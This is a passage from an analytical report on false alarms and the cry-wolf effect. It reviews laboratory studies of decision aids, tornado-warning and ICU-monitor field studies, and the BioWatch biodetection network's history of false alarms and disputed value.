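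The cause of this effect is less certain. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the miss group only eight, so the interruptions alone might explain some of the damage. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss and so may make people distrust the whole device. Another experiment tested aids that were 55% to 100% reliable and found that each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance, though false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance.

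These results cover only how errors harm the operator's work, not the harm from missed threats, so they can't show that a designer should accept more misses to avoid false alarms.

### When an aid is worse than none

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse at monitoring the gauge than those with no aid. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon concluded that an aid does more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* discusses evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

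The 70% figure is easy to misapply to standing detectors. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, including those where it raises no alarm. The network software in the earlier example is right about 99.9% of the time, far above 70%, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms are true. Reliability and the share of alarms that are true are much closer in an experiment where failures occur in half the trials. Even there, equally reliable aids can affect performance differently. Dixon's two faulty aids were both 60% reliable, but only the one with false alarms made gauge monitoring significantly worse than no aid.

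### Rare threats are harder to recognize

The earlier overload calculations assumed that analysts recognize every real threat they read about. Experiments on visual search suggest that analysts will miss some real threats when these are rare, even if they trust the detector and have plenty of time.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The experiment involved no alarm, so false alarms could not have caused the increase.

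Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They want stronger evidence before they report a target and give up the search sooner, which also leads them to raise fewer false alarms. Some of the misses may just be hasty key presses, however, since people in another experiment could catch their own mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer.

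People can miss far more targets when the targets are rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from an airport-screening game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found only 27% of these rare items but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players had no professional duty to find anything, but the game came closer to the rarity of real threats than most laboratory tasks do.

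The same pattern appears in simulated computer security work. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer and colleagues found that people did worse at a cyber-defense monitoring task when threats were less likely and when events arrived faster, and they reported a high mental workload. In an email experiment, each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant saw only three attacks at that rate, so the result is weak evidence of how any one participant would do over a longer period.

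For an analyst who reads alerts, the frequency of targets is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real attacks. At the loose threshold in the network example, the PPV was 0.9%, close to the 1% condition in Wolfe's experiment. If analysts missed 30% of the real attacks at that PPV, the company would stop 63% of attacks instead of 90%, even with enough staff to read every alert. A stricter threshold may therefore help, apart from any effect on trust or workload, by making real attacks more common among the alerts people see. But blocking obvious attacks automatically can have the opposite effect, because the attacks left for people to find are rarer.

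It is difficult to train people not to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce these misses in seven ways, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when they mixed in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

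A recent experiment had more success by scattering known targets through the task and giving feedback on each one. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target the researchers planted most often. A security team that plants fake attacks to keep its analysts alert may likewise improve their detection of the kinds of attack it plants but help little with other kinds.

### Adding a probability to the warning

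In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Susan Joslyn compared two ways of getting people to heed warnings: raising fewer false alarms and telling people how likely the event is. The details below come from LeClerc's dissertation, which appears to describe the same experiment.

In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, students managed a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads against ice, with advice from a computerized decision aid. In 60 of the trials, the aid recommended salting 42 times, and on 25 of those nights the temperature stayed above freezing. The advice was sound because ice cost far more than salt, but students followed it for an average of only three trials before they stopped.

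For the new experiment, LeClerc recruited 388 psychology students and analyzed the results of 354. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Each student made 60 decisions. The aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of these groups also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

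The table combines the groups with and without probabilities. The cost is the average expected cost of a student's decisions, so a lucky night without ice doesn't lower it.

| Aid recommends salting at | Freezing nights missed by the aid, of 18 | False alarm ratio | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 68% | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 2 | 64% | 2.63 | $1,019 |
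| 30% | 6 | 60% | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 11 | 53% | 2.76 | $1,020 |

There was a moderate cry-wolf effect. Expected costs fell by $44 a night, or about 0.6 standard deviations, as the threshold rose from 10% to 30%. Trust rose by about half a standard deviation over the whole range of thresholds. Decisions stopped improving above 30%, perhaps because the aid missed so many freezing nights.

Trust and behavior also diverged. Students gave the 40% aid the highest trust ratings, yet their decisions matched its advice no more often than those of the control group, who never saw the advice. A survey of trust could therefore give a misleading picture of whether people will act. (LeClerc's measure of compliance includes following advice not to salt, so it mixes what Meyer and colleagues call compliance and reliance.)

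Stating the probability reduced costs more than cutting false alarms did. Students who saw only the advice of the 20% aid, which had the best threshold for the costs, made decisions that cost $1,050 a night. Raising the threshold to 30% reduced this by $16, which was not statistically significant, and left compliance unchanged. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability reduced the cost by $59, or about 0.9 standard deviations. Someone who always followed the 20% aid would have paid $920, so adding the probability removed almost half of the avoidable cost. It also increased compliance, but the rise in trust was not statistically significant.

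In Bolton and Katok's forecasting game, probabilities also persuaded more people to take protective action than flat recommendations did, because the false certainty of a recommendation made it more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving people both kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster had used the risk to reach a recommendation did not seem to be a good substitute for giving the probability.

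LeClerc took his probabilities from real weather forecasts, which meteorologists can check against thousands of past nights. A probability attached to a BioWatch alarm would rest on a guessed base rate, so no one could check it in this way.

### Showing confidence with an alert

Security software often displays a confidence score with each alert. The weather results suggest that this should help, but other experiments are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgments with an aid that displayed its own answer and a confidence level. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if it favored neither answer and targets were present in half the trials. People still used it poorly, combining its judgments with their own far less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

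Colcombe studied people who were also doing another task. Lowering the alarm threshold made them worse at that task, and grading alerts by likelihood did not reduce this effect. LeClerc's students only had to decide whether to apply salt. An analyst with a queue to clear may not have time to weigh a percentage, and a graded alert interrupts other work just as a plain one does.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the idea to security alerts, but with simulated analysts. They trained two detection models on a public set of network traffic and represented each display by a fixed rule for passing an alert on:

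- With no confidence shown, the simulated analyst passed on alerts that the model scored at 50% or higher.
- With raw scores shown, the cutoff rose to 70%, on the assumption that analysts would wait for high confidence.
- With corrected scores and a recommendation based on costs, it fell to about 9%, because a missed attack counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Alerts with corrected scores close to 50% also went through.

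For the simpler model, there were 23,693 missed attacks with no confidence shown, 32,490 with raw scores and 2,286 with the recommendation. False alarms rose from 12,959 with no confidence shown to 20,396 with the recommendation.

The simulation shows that a lower cutoff catches more attacks, which follows from the classic threshold rule. It doesn't test whether the display would change what people do, because the simulated analysts have no cry-wolf effect built in and follow every recommendation however many false alarms they have seen. Chowdhury and Tanvir acknowledge that simulated behavior can't fully represent real analysts, and they have planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners.

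### Forty minutes instead of years

Students in Dixon's experiment completed 80 trials in 40 minutes, and the screen flashed green or red after each one to tell them whether they had been right. LeClerc's students could win $3 for matching the result they would have got by following the aid's advice, plus $1 for every $5,000 of play money beyond that. A health officer, by contrast, may wait years between alarms, may never learn whether a decision was right, and could cause deaths with a wrong one. The overall effect of these differences is hard to predict, because higher stakes should make people more careful, but years of false alarms could wear down trust that would survive an hour in a laboratory.

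True alarms also made up a far larger share of all alarms in the experiments than they do in a real watch. The share was at least 25% in Bliss's study, 56% for Dixon's false-alarm group and between 32% and 47% in LeClerc's study. The time needed to run sessions partly explains this. At the network example's PPV of 0.9%, a researcher would have to present about 1,100 alarms to show a participant ten true ones, which would take more than nine hours at 30 seconds per alarm.

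Bliss tested no PPV below 25%, which leaves the most important part of the response curve unmeasured. If probability matching held at the company's PPV, analysts would act on about one alert in 112, and the company would stop fewer than 1% of attacks. Analysts might instead keep responding at some minimum rate because checking alerts is their job, or they might give up on the alarms altogether at a much higher PPV.

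## Field studies of tornado warnings and hospital monitors

Tornado warnings and hospital monitors provide many alarms, frequent real events and a record of what happened afterwards, all of which are mostly missing from systems that watch for rare attacks. The monitors at a single intensive care bed can sound more alarms in a day than BioWatch laboratories confirmed in a decade. About 1,200 tornadoes occur in the United States each year, so people in the worst-hit regions experience both true and false warnings. They also risk their lives when they ignore a warning, whereas the students in LeClerc's research risked play money.

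### How a tornado warning is scored

A forecaster at the National Weather Service (NWS) issues a tornado warning when a tornado is present or seems about to form. The warning covers a stated area and period, and the official advice is to shelter immediately. The warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down in that area during that period. If the tornado touches down just outside the area, arrives after the warning has expired or leaves no evidence that the NWS can confirm, it counts as a false alarm. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives a national false alarm ratio of 74% over five years.

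Researchers also calculate the false alarm ratio for single counties. A county with 12 warnings in five years, ten of them false, has a ratio of 83%. If a tornado had followed one of those ten warnings, the ratio would have been 75%, so local ratios depend heavily on chance.

Residents never see this score, and the NWS has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why. A warning that counts as correct may also look false to most people who received it if the tornado struck the other end of the warned area.

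### Deaths and injuries

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for a cry-wolf effect by testing whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where the local false alarm ratio was higher. Their regression held other factors constant, including the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

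This is the most direct evidence that false alarms cost lives, because it measures the harm itself. But casualty records don't show who heard a warning or how they responded, so it is an inference that false alarms led to deaths by changing people's behavior. The false alarm ratio also varies by region, as do other factors that affect tornado deaths. The Southeast has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to warn about accurately. It also has many mobile homes, which offer little protection, and most US tornado deaths have occurred there. A regression can separate these influences only to the extent that its data measure them.

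### What residents say they did

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within a few weeks of 17 local weather events, mostly tornadoes, and interviewed 804 people. Their published correlations imply that about 37% had taken shelter, 47% had looked for more information or protected their property, and 16% had done nothing. Most of these residents therefore took some action, whereas Axelsson expected operators to lose trust by the time half of a device's alarms were false. Under the probability matching that Bliss found in the laboratory, only about a quarter of people would respond when three-quarters of warnings are false.

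The figures probably overstate the response to a warning alone. At least 14 of the 17 events involved a real tornado, so some people could see or hear the danger. Only 11% of the sampled households gave an interview, and those who had taken the storm seriously may have been more willing to talk.

People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

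Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result, with good reason. Everyone interviewed about the same event shared one county ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different ratios. An ordinary regression treats the answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Their model also left out storm strength, although the events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes rated EF4, the second-highest level on the damage scale. If the counties with high ratios happened to have milder storms, their residents would have had less reason to shelter.

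Another finding casts doubt on distrust as the mechanism. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. In the regression, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were, and their impressions did not predict whether they acted. If distrust had kept people from acting, those impressions should have predicted it. Residents may have learned from experience without being able to say how often warnings were false, or something else about these counties may have affected how residents responded.

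People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, while 35% described a warning issued without good reason. Another 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. Answers to a survey question about "false alarms" therefore reflect partly how people define the term and partly how much they blame the forecaster.

### The opposite result in the Southeast

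For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys in 12 southeastern states in 2016, with about 4,000 usable responses. They matched each respondent's zip code to five years of tornado warnings in the same county. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, but respondents estimated it at 39%, and the actual and estimated ratios were uncorrelated.

The county's actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. A ratio ten points higher went with odds of acting that were 3% to 6% higher, but neither figure differs reliably from zero. The margins of error extend to a fall of about 6% at most, whereas the telephone survey found a fall of 18%, so the two results seem to conflict.

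Differences in design may explain part of it. Restricting the study to one region removes some of the confounding that affects national comparisons, but it leaves nearly all the counties with very high false alarm ratios. People may respond about equally to warnings that are false 80% of the time and 95% of the time, and still respond more to warnings that are false only half the time. The counties also averaged about 12 or 13 warnings each, so chance alone would make their ratios vary by about nine percentage points, compared with an actual spread of about 14. Noise on that scale would hide part of a real effect. Finally, people in the regional study were recalling a tornado that might have happened years earlier, while Trainor's respondents described one from the past few weeks.

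Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they had acted. They call this counterintuitive, but acting on warnings may have led people to perceive more false alarms, since someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more occasions to notice that no tornado came. By contrast, Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that Nebraska undergraduates who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

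The respondents' predictions of their own behavior were also inconclusive. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them. Relief increased more than any other emotion when a warning proved false, and anger did not change measurably. Among those who explained why they had not acted, 1,341 said they had not thought the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

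The tornado studies are compatible with a modest cry-wolf effect. The casualty study provides the strongest evidence for it. The telephone survey also supports it, but with weak data, and the southeastern surveys found no effect. None of the studies shows the near-total loss of response in the fable.

### Raising the threshold in 2012

Forecasters have also changed their warning threshold, which provides a natural experiment. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined 31 years of warnings and found an abrupt change in 2012. It followed calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri. The table averages their yearly figures before and after the change:

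| Share of tornadoes | 2008–2011 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Warned before touchdown | 66% | 53% |
| Warned only after touchdown | 9% | 12% |
| Never warned | 25% | 35% |

The false alarm ratio fell from about 75% to about 70% across the same change. When forecasters warned before touchdown, the average advance notice also fell, from 18.8 minutes in the years up to 2011 to 15.6 minutes afterward, partly because the usual length of a warning was cut from 45 minutes to 30.

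Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had moved along the same trade-off curve by demanding stronger evidence before they warned, with no change in their ability to recognize tornadoes. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes was similar in both periods, so the storms don't explain the change. Forecasters were under no similar pressure to reduce false alarms in severe thunderstorm warnings, and their performance on those warnings hardly changed in 2012.

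Detection fell from 66% to 53% at the higher threshold, so under the protection formula the share of people who respond would have to rise by about a quarter just to keep protection constant. Even the telephone survey's favorable estimate of the cry-wolf effect implies that a five-point fall in the false alarm ratio would raise the share who shelter only from about 37% to 41%, an increase of about a tenth.

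This calculation exaggerates the loss because it counts every tornado equally, and most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak. Forecasters had been warning in advance of about 90% of tornadoes in the third-highest damage category and 60% to 70% of those in the two lowest, and the later drop was mostly in the lowest categories. If the missed tornadoes would have hurt few people anyway, a small gain in response to the strong ones could justify the change.

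Brooks and Correia did not measure casualties, so their data can't show whether the change saved lives. Simply comparing deaths before and after 2012 would be misleading, because 2008 and 2011 were exceptionally active years and the later years had fewer tornadoes. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons defended the reduction in false alarms despite the missed storms, citing his finding that tornadoes are deadlier where the false alarm ratio is high. The newspaper reported that average notice had fallen from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015. The official average counts an unwarned tornado as zero minutes, so it falls both when warnings come later and when forecasters issue fewer of them.

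An earlier reform reduced the burden of warnings by shrinking the area each one covered. Until October 2007, forecasters warned whole counties. Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Forecasters have since drawn the warned area around the storm, which spares people elsewhere in the county. Brooks and Correia saw little or no change in detection or advance notice when this began. Warning fewer people about each storm therefore seems to have caused far fewer additional missed tornadoes than warning about fewer storms did.

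### Alarms in intensive care

A hospital monitor continuously measures a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit, its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or a sensor fails. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units treated 461 patients that month.

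The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

To find out how many were false, four nurses with research doctorates examined 12,671 alarms for six abnormal rhythms. They compared all seven available views of the heart's electrical activity, called leads, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but the artery still showed a regular pulse, the alarm was false. In a test on 300 alarms, pairs of nurses agreed 95% of the time. The results differed widely by rhythm:

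| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective pulse) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |
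| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

The last column of the table, which Drew and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the false alarm ratio. The first three alarms share one sound, a continuous series of three beeps. When a nurse hears it, the chance that the alarm is true is about 18%. If the screen identifies the rhythm as ventricular fibrillation, the chance is 68%. With a separate sound for each alarm, nurses would have this information without looking at the screen.

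One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined. Six of this patient's seven leads had a weak electrical signal, so the monitor kept failing to count heartbeats, although the seventh was clear enough. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of everyone else's were false too. The nurses' rules may have led them to slightly overcount false alarms. For the three most dangerous rhythms, they classed an alarm lasting over a minute as false if the medical record showed no sign of an emergency, so a real emergency that staff had missed would count as a false alarm.

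Many true alarms needed no action either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. Counting false alarms, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 met that standard. Those 12 came from six patients in mortal danger, one of whom survived to leave the hospital.

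Published ranges mix these situations. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, gives a range of 85% to 99% for alarms that were "false or clinically insignificant", a category that includes benign triggers such as a real but brief run of fast heartbeats.

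These counts show that nurses hear a great many alarms that require no action from them, but not whether nurses respond more slowly as a result, because Drew and colleagues recorded the monitors and not the staff. Drew and colleagues also describe a death in 2010 that followed repeated alarms for a low heart rate. No one working on the unit remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue. The staff may have stopped trusting the alarms, or they may have been overloaded. The systematic review reports that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, so a nurse who ignores one alarm may be dealing with another.

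### Settings and delays

In the San Francisco study, two monitor settings produced more than 30,000 alarms in six days for one patient, about 211 an hour, for a condition that the staff already knew about. The patient had lasting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a heart rate of about 130 to 135. The hospital had set the limit for a high heart rate at 130, while the manufacturer's limit was 150. The hospital had also given atrial fibrillation an audible alarm, which the manufacturer had set as a silent message. A nurse could have changed both settings for this patient but did not.

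Such cases suggest looking for the few sources that produce most of the alarms before raising a threshold for everyone. Adjusting the settings for one patient also leaves the monitors just as sensitive for the others.

Delaying alarms can also reduce their number. The cardiac unit's monitors checked the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat signal that can change when the heart muscle lacks blood. The usual definition requires the change to last at least a minute, but the monitors raised an alarm sooner. Of 6,196 such alarms, 91% lasted a minute or less. A one-minute delay would have prevented nearly all of these while keeping every alarm that lasted clearly longer than a minute.

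Delaying an alarm is more dangerous when the emergency develops faster, so a hospital needs a separate delay for each type of alarm. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding a ventricular tachycardia alarm would have kept all 12 alarms that met the guideline, but it would also have delayed the response to those patients by half a minute when they most needed help quickly.

These projections from recordings estimate how many alarms a delay would have removed, but they can't show whether nurses would answer the remaining alarms faster or whether the delay would harm anyone. A trial would need to measure both, and harm is much harder to measure than the number of alarms. In the San Francisco units, 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. A new setting that increased arrests by 10% would add fewer than two patients a month, well within normal variation. At that rate, a before-and-after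 comparison would need about eight years of records on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A few months with fewer alarms and no visible rise in deaths are therefore very weak evidence that a new setting is safe.

### Learning from true alarms

Nurses and residents of tornado regions can adjust their trust in alarms by seeing which ones were real. A nurse can often tell within seconds by looking at the patient. Residents get slower and poorer feedback, but a tornado that follows a warning is hard to miss. Officials who respond to BioWatch have never had a true alarm to learn from, so response rates among nurses and residents may overestimate theirs.

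The southeastern surveys come closest to the case of a detection system whose alarms have all been false. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. Across the surveys, people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were no less likely to report acting on warnings, which suggests that a long local run of false alarms need not stop people from responding. But these people knew that tornadoes were real and had probably seen the damage in nearby counties on the news, whereas health officers have no neighboring city where BioWatch has detected an attack.

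The lessons about reducing alarms depend less on how often the threat occurs. A security team can look for the few computers that produce most of its alerts, just as a hospital can look for the few patients who produce most of its alarms. The team can also send each alert only to the people whose systems are affected. Delaying an alert is easier to justify for harmless activity that ends quickly than for an attack that does its damage in the first minute.

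A rare-threat system can't check how many more threats it misses after raising its threshold. After 2012 the NWS could count the extra tornadoes it had missed, because tornadoes leave damage whether or not anyone warned of them. A security team learns of some missed attacks, often late, and may never learn of others. In a year without an attack, BioWatch would have no data on whether a higher threshold makes it miss more.

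## BioWatch's false alarms and disputed value

DHS built BioWatch in a hurry, placing collectors in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of President George W. Bush announcing the program in his 2003 State of the Union address. In 2005, DHS added ten areas and put indoor collectors in three places it considered high-risk. By 2015 the network had about 600 collectors and an annual budget of nearly $87 million, according to GAO.

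### From the filter to the medicine

Every step up to the declaration of a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR) has a time limit. After that, the pace depends mostly on local officials:

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Draw air through a filter | Collector | Up to 24 hours |
| Fetch the filter and take it to the laboratory | Field staff | Up to 4 hours |
| Screen for each agent's DNA and verify any positive | Public health laboratory | Up to 8 hours |
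| Assess the BAR | Local committee | Varies (one official took an extra hour before any national call) |
| Hold a national conference call | Local and federal officials | Usually 1 to 2 hours after the local call |
| Release and hand out medicine | Health authorities | No fixed time |

An organism can produce a BAR about 12 hours after landing on the filter if it lands just before staff collect the filter, but may take 36 hours if it lands at the start of the sampling day.

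A verified positive from a single collector is enough for a BAR. If DHS counts by collector, as its definition suggests, a cloud that drifts over three collectors could produce three BARs. That may be one reason published counts differ.

When officials assess a BAR, they consider known threats and may ask for more laboratory work. The DNA test also reacts to dead organisms, so a laboratory may try to grow the organism to find out whether it is alive and which antibiotics it resists. If officials conclude that there has been an attack, they must work out who was exposed, mobilize stockpiled medicine, set up places to hand it out and record who has received it. Many jurisdictions were unsure how they would respond. In some cases, more than half still wanted guidance on handling various detections, according to summaries of DHS exercises that GAO reviewed.

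### Twelve years of alarms

GAO gives these yearly counts, along with the dates on which BioWatch changed its tests:

| Year | BARs | Change to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 | |
| 2004 | 19 | |
| 2005 | 4 | |
| 2006 | 9 | |
| 2007 | 31 | |
| 2008 | 16 | March: tests for *Brucella* dropped |
| 2009 | 20 | |
| 2010 | 23 | |
| 2011 | 14 | August: stricter threshold; November: new screening tests begin |
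| 2012 | 5 | December: new verification tests for *Francisella* |
| 2013 | 0 | |
| 2014 | 0 | |
| Total | 149 | |

From 2005 to 2012, BioWatch produced about 15 BARs a year across some 30 areas, or one every two years in the average area. That is too few for overload to explain any reluctance to act on them. A BioWatch committee has time to meet about each one, whereas an intensive care nurse in San Francisco might hear dozens of alarms in a shift.

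All 149 BARs came from the tests for two organisms, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, the tularemia bacterium. The tests for the other agents, including anthrax, never produced one, so officials who had learned to doubt tularemia alarms would have had much less reason to doubt a BAR for anthrax.

They still couldn't assume the alarm was true. With no false alarms in 12 years, the rate for these other agents is probably below one every four years across the whole network. If a detectable anthrax attack happens once a century and false anthrax alarms happen once every four years, about 4% of anthrax alarms would be true. If false alarms also happen once a century, half would be true. Twelve years without a false alarm is too short a record to tell which rate is right.

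### The relatives of the tularemia bacterium

Before BioWatch, scientists had done little research on the harmless relatives that apparently set off most of the BARs, because they had no reason to measure how common these bacteria were. DHS therefore started testing city air for the bacterium that causes tularemia without knowing how often the air contained similar bacteria.

Verification did not remove these false alarms, because an organism that caused a false positive on the first test could also cause one on the later tests. Until late 2011, both the screening and the verification tests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

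BioWatch made three changes in 2011 and 2012 to reduce false positives. It set a stricter threshold, which generally makes a test less sensitive. It adopted new screening tests from the Department of Defense that looked for different stretches of DNA. It also introduced new *Francisella* tests, which laboratories ran after a positive screening result to tell disease-causing species from harmless ones. The *Francisella* tests addressed the known cause of the false alarms without changing the tests for other agents.

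BARs fell to zero for the next two years. GAO considered this consistent with better tests but did not analyze the cause, and it noted that the yearly counts had varied widely before. The drop to five in 2012 came before the last change could have had much effect, so the earlier changes or chance must explain it. Chance is plausible for that year, since there were only four BARs in 2005 under the old tests. Two years in a row with none is harder to attribute to chance, because no earlier year had fewer than four. The new tests probably reduced false alarms, but the counts can't show how much each change contributed or how much the stricter threshold reduced sensitivity.

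Because bacteria evolve and new relatives appear, the National Academies has recommended that BioWatch keep checking its tests against updated collections of related organisms. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told GAO that DHS had invested little in finding out what DNA is normally in the air. DHS officials answered that they use data from daily operations to learn this.

### Alarms during an outbreak

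BARs resumed after 2014. BioWatch's manager, Mike Walter, told a July 2016 workshop that there had been 160 since 2003, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing BioWatch Capabilities Through Technology and Collaboration* (2017). If that count was exact, about 11 occurred in 2015 and the first half of 2016. DHS does not appear to have published yearly counts since 2014.

Several of the new BARs had a different explanation from the old ones. Michelle Hohensee, who led BioWatch's local coordinators, said that *F. tularensis* increased in one jurisdiction in 2015 and that multiple BARs there reflected a public health problem. Walter said the problem was an outbreak of a disease usually spread by insects or ticks, and that the network had still detected the organism in the air. He took the detection as proof that the system works.

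The outbreak showed that the network could detect the natural organism in ordinary city air, which DHS's laboratory tests could not show. But Mark Buttner, a public health researcher from Las Vegas, pointed out that nobody knew how much of it had been in the air or where it had come from. Without that information, the outbreak can't be used to estimate how often the network would miss a similar amount. For example, five days of detections would mean a detection rate of 17% if the organism was in the air on 30 days, but 83% if it was there on only six.

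The outbreak also complicates the dispute over the term "false positive". By the National Academies' definition, these BARs were false because there had been no attack. But calling in a health officer was worthwhile when a dangerous organism was in the air during an outbreak, and not when the alarm came from a harmless relative. DHS tends to group the two kinds of alarm together. Walter cited all 160 BARs when he said the system had worked well, while CDC officials and others describe the first 149 as false positives. Walter's description fits the 2015 alarms better than the earlier ones, most of which apparently came from an organism that doesn't cause illness.

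### Setting the alarm aside

BioWatch signaled tularemia at the 2008 Democratic National Convention in Denver on its closing day, when Barack Obama was to accept the presidential nomination. State health officials spent six hours deliberating and doing further tests, then decided the alert was wrong. The speech went ahead on schedule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*, other alarms led to tense discussions about evacuating people, handing out medicine or closing major venues. Each time, the authorities disregarded BioWatch, "sometimes with great trepidation".

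Some positive results were easier to interpret. The Issaquah Reporter described one for the tularemia bacterium in east King County, Washington. The amount was close to the lowest the test could detect, and a second test found nothing. Rabbits and rodents, including squirrels, commonly carry the bacterium throughout the state.

These decisions could reflect sound verification or lost trust. The Denver officials acted as if the alarm might be real, spending six hours on it even though there had been 71 BARs across the country without an attack by the end of 2007. Their caution may not be typical, because a presidential nominee was about to speak to a large crowd at the site.

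The outcomes don't settle the question either, because a committee would have been right every time whether it investigated each BAR with care or dismissed them all without discussion. To tell which it did, a researcher would need to know whether deliberations became shorter as false alarms accumulated, and whether officials kept asking for more samples. Researchers could also present committees with evidence of a real attack in an exercise and measure how long they take to act. Daren Brabham, a communication researcher at the 2016 workshop, proposed a study of how different cities use the system and handle false positives.

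There is a good case for checking a BAR before handing out medicine. If every BAR has the same chance of being true, 160 in a row without an attack suggest that the chance is below about 2%. At 2%, the classic threshold rule would still justify handing out medicine at once if missing an attack were more than about 50 times as bad as a needless campaign, and it could well be. But officials can also run another test first. If that takes six hours and the delay causes few deaths, it is better than either acting at once or doing nothing.

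Waiting for patients is harder to defend, because BioWatch is supposed to give warning before exposed people would typically develop symptoms. The officials who told the National Academies committee that they would wait for illness would get no head start on treatment, although the BAR might prompt hospitals to prepare. The CDC's refusal to release medicine on a BioWatch alert alone is less extreme, because the agency could still act on an alert backed by other evidence, such as another positive sample.

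Public health officials at a 2009 workshop run by Sandia National Laboratories also largely agreed that they would lose credibility if they wrongly took a drastic step. When officials set a false BAR aside, most residents experience no disruption and have little reason to distrust the next public warning. The false alarms instead burden the committee, which has to keep taking BARs seriously.

### Local officials who value the network

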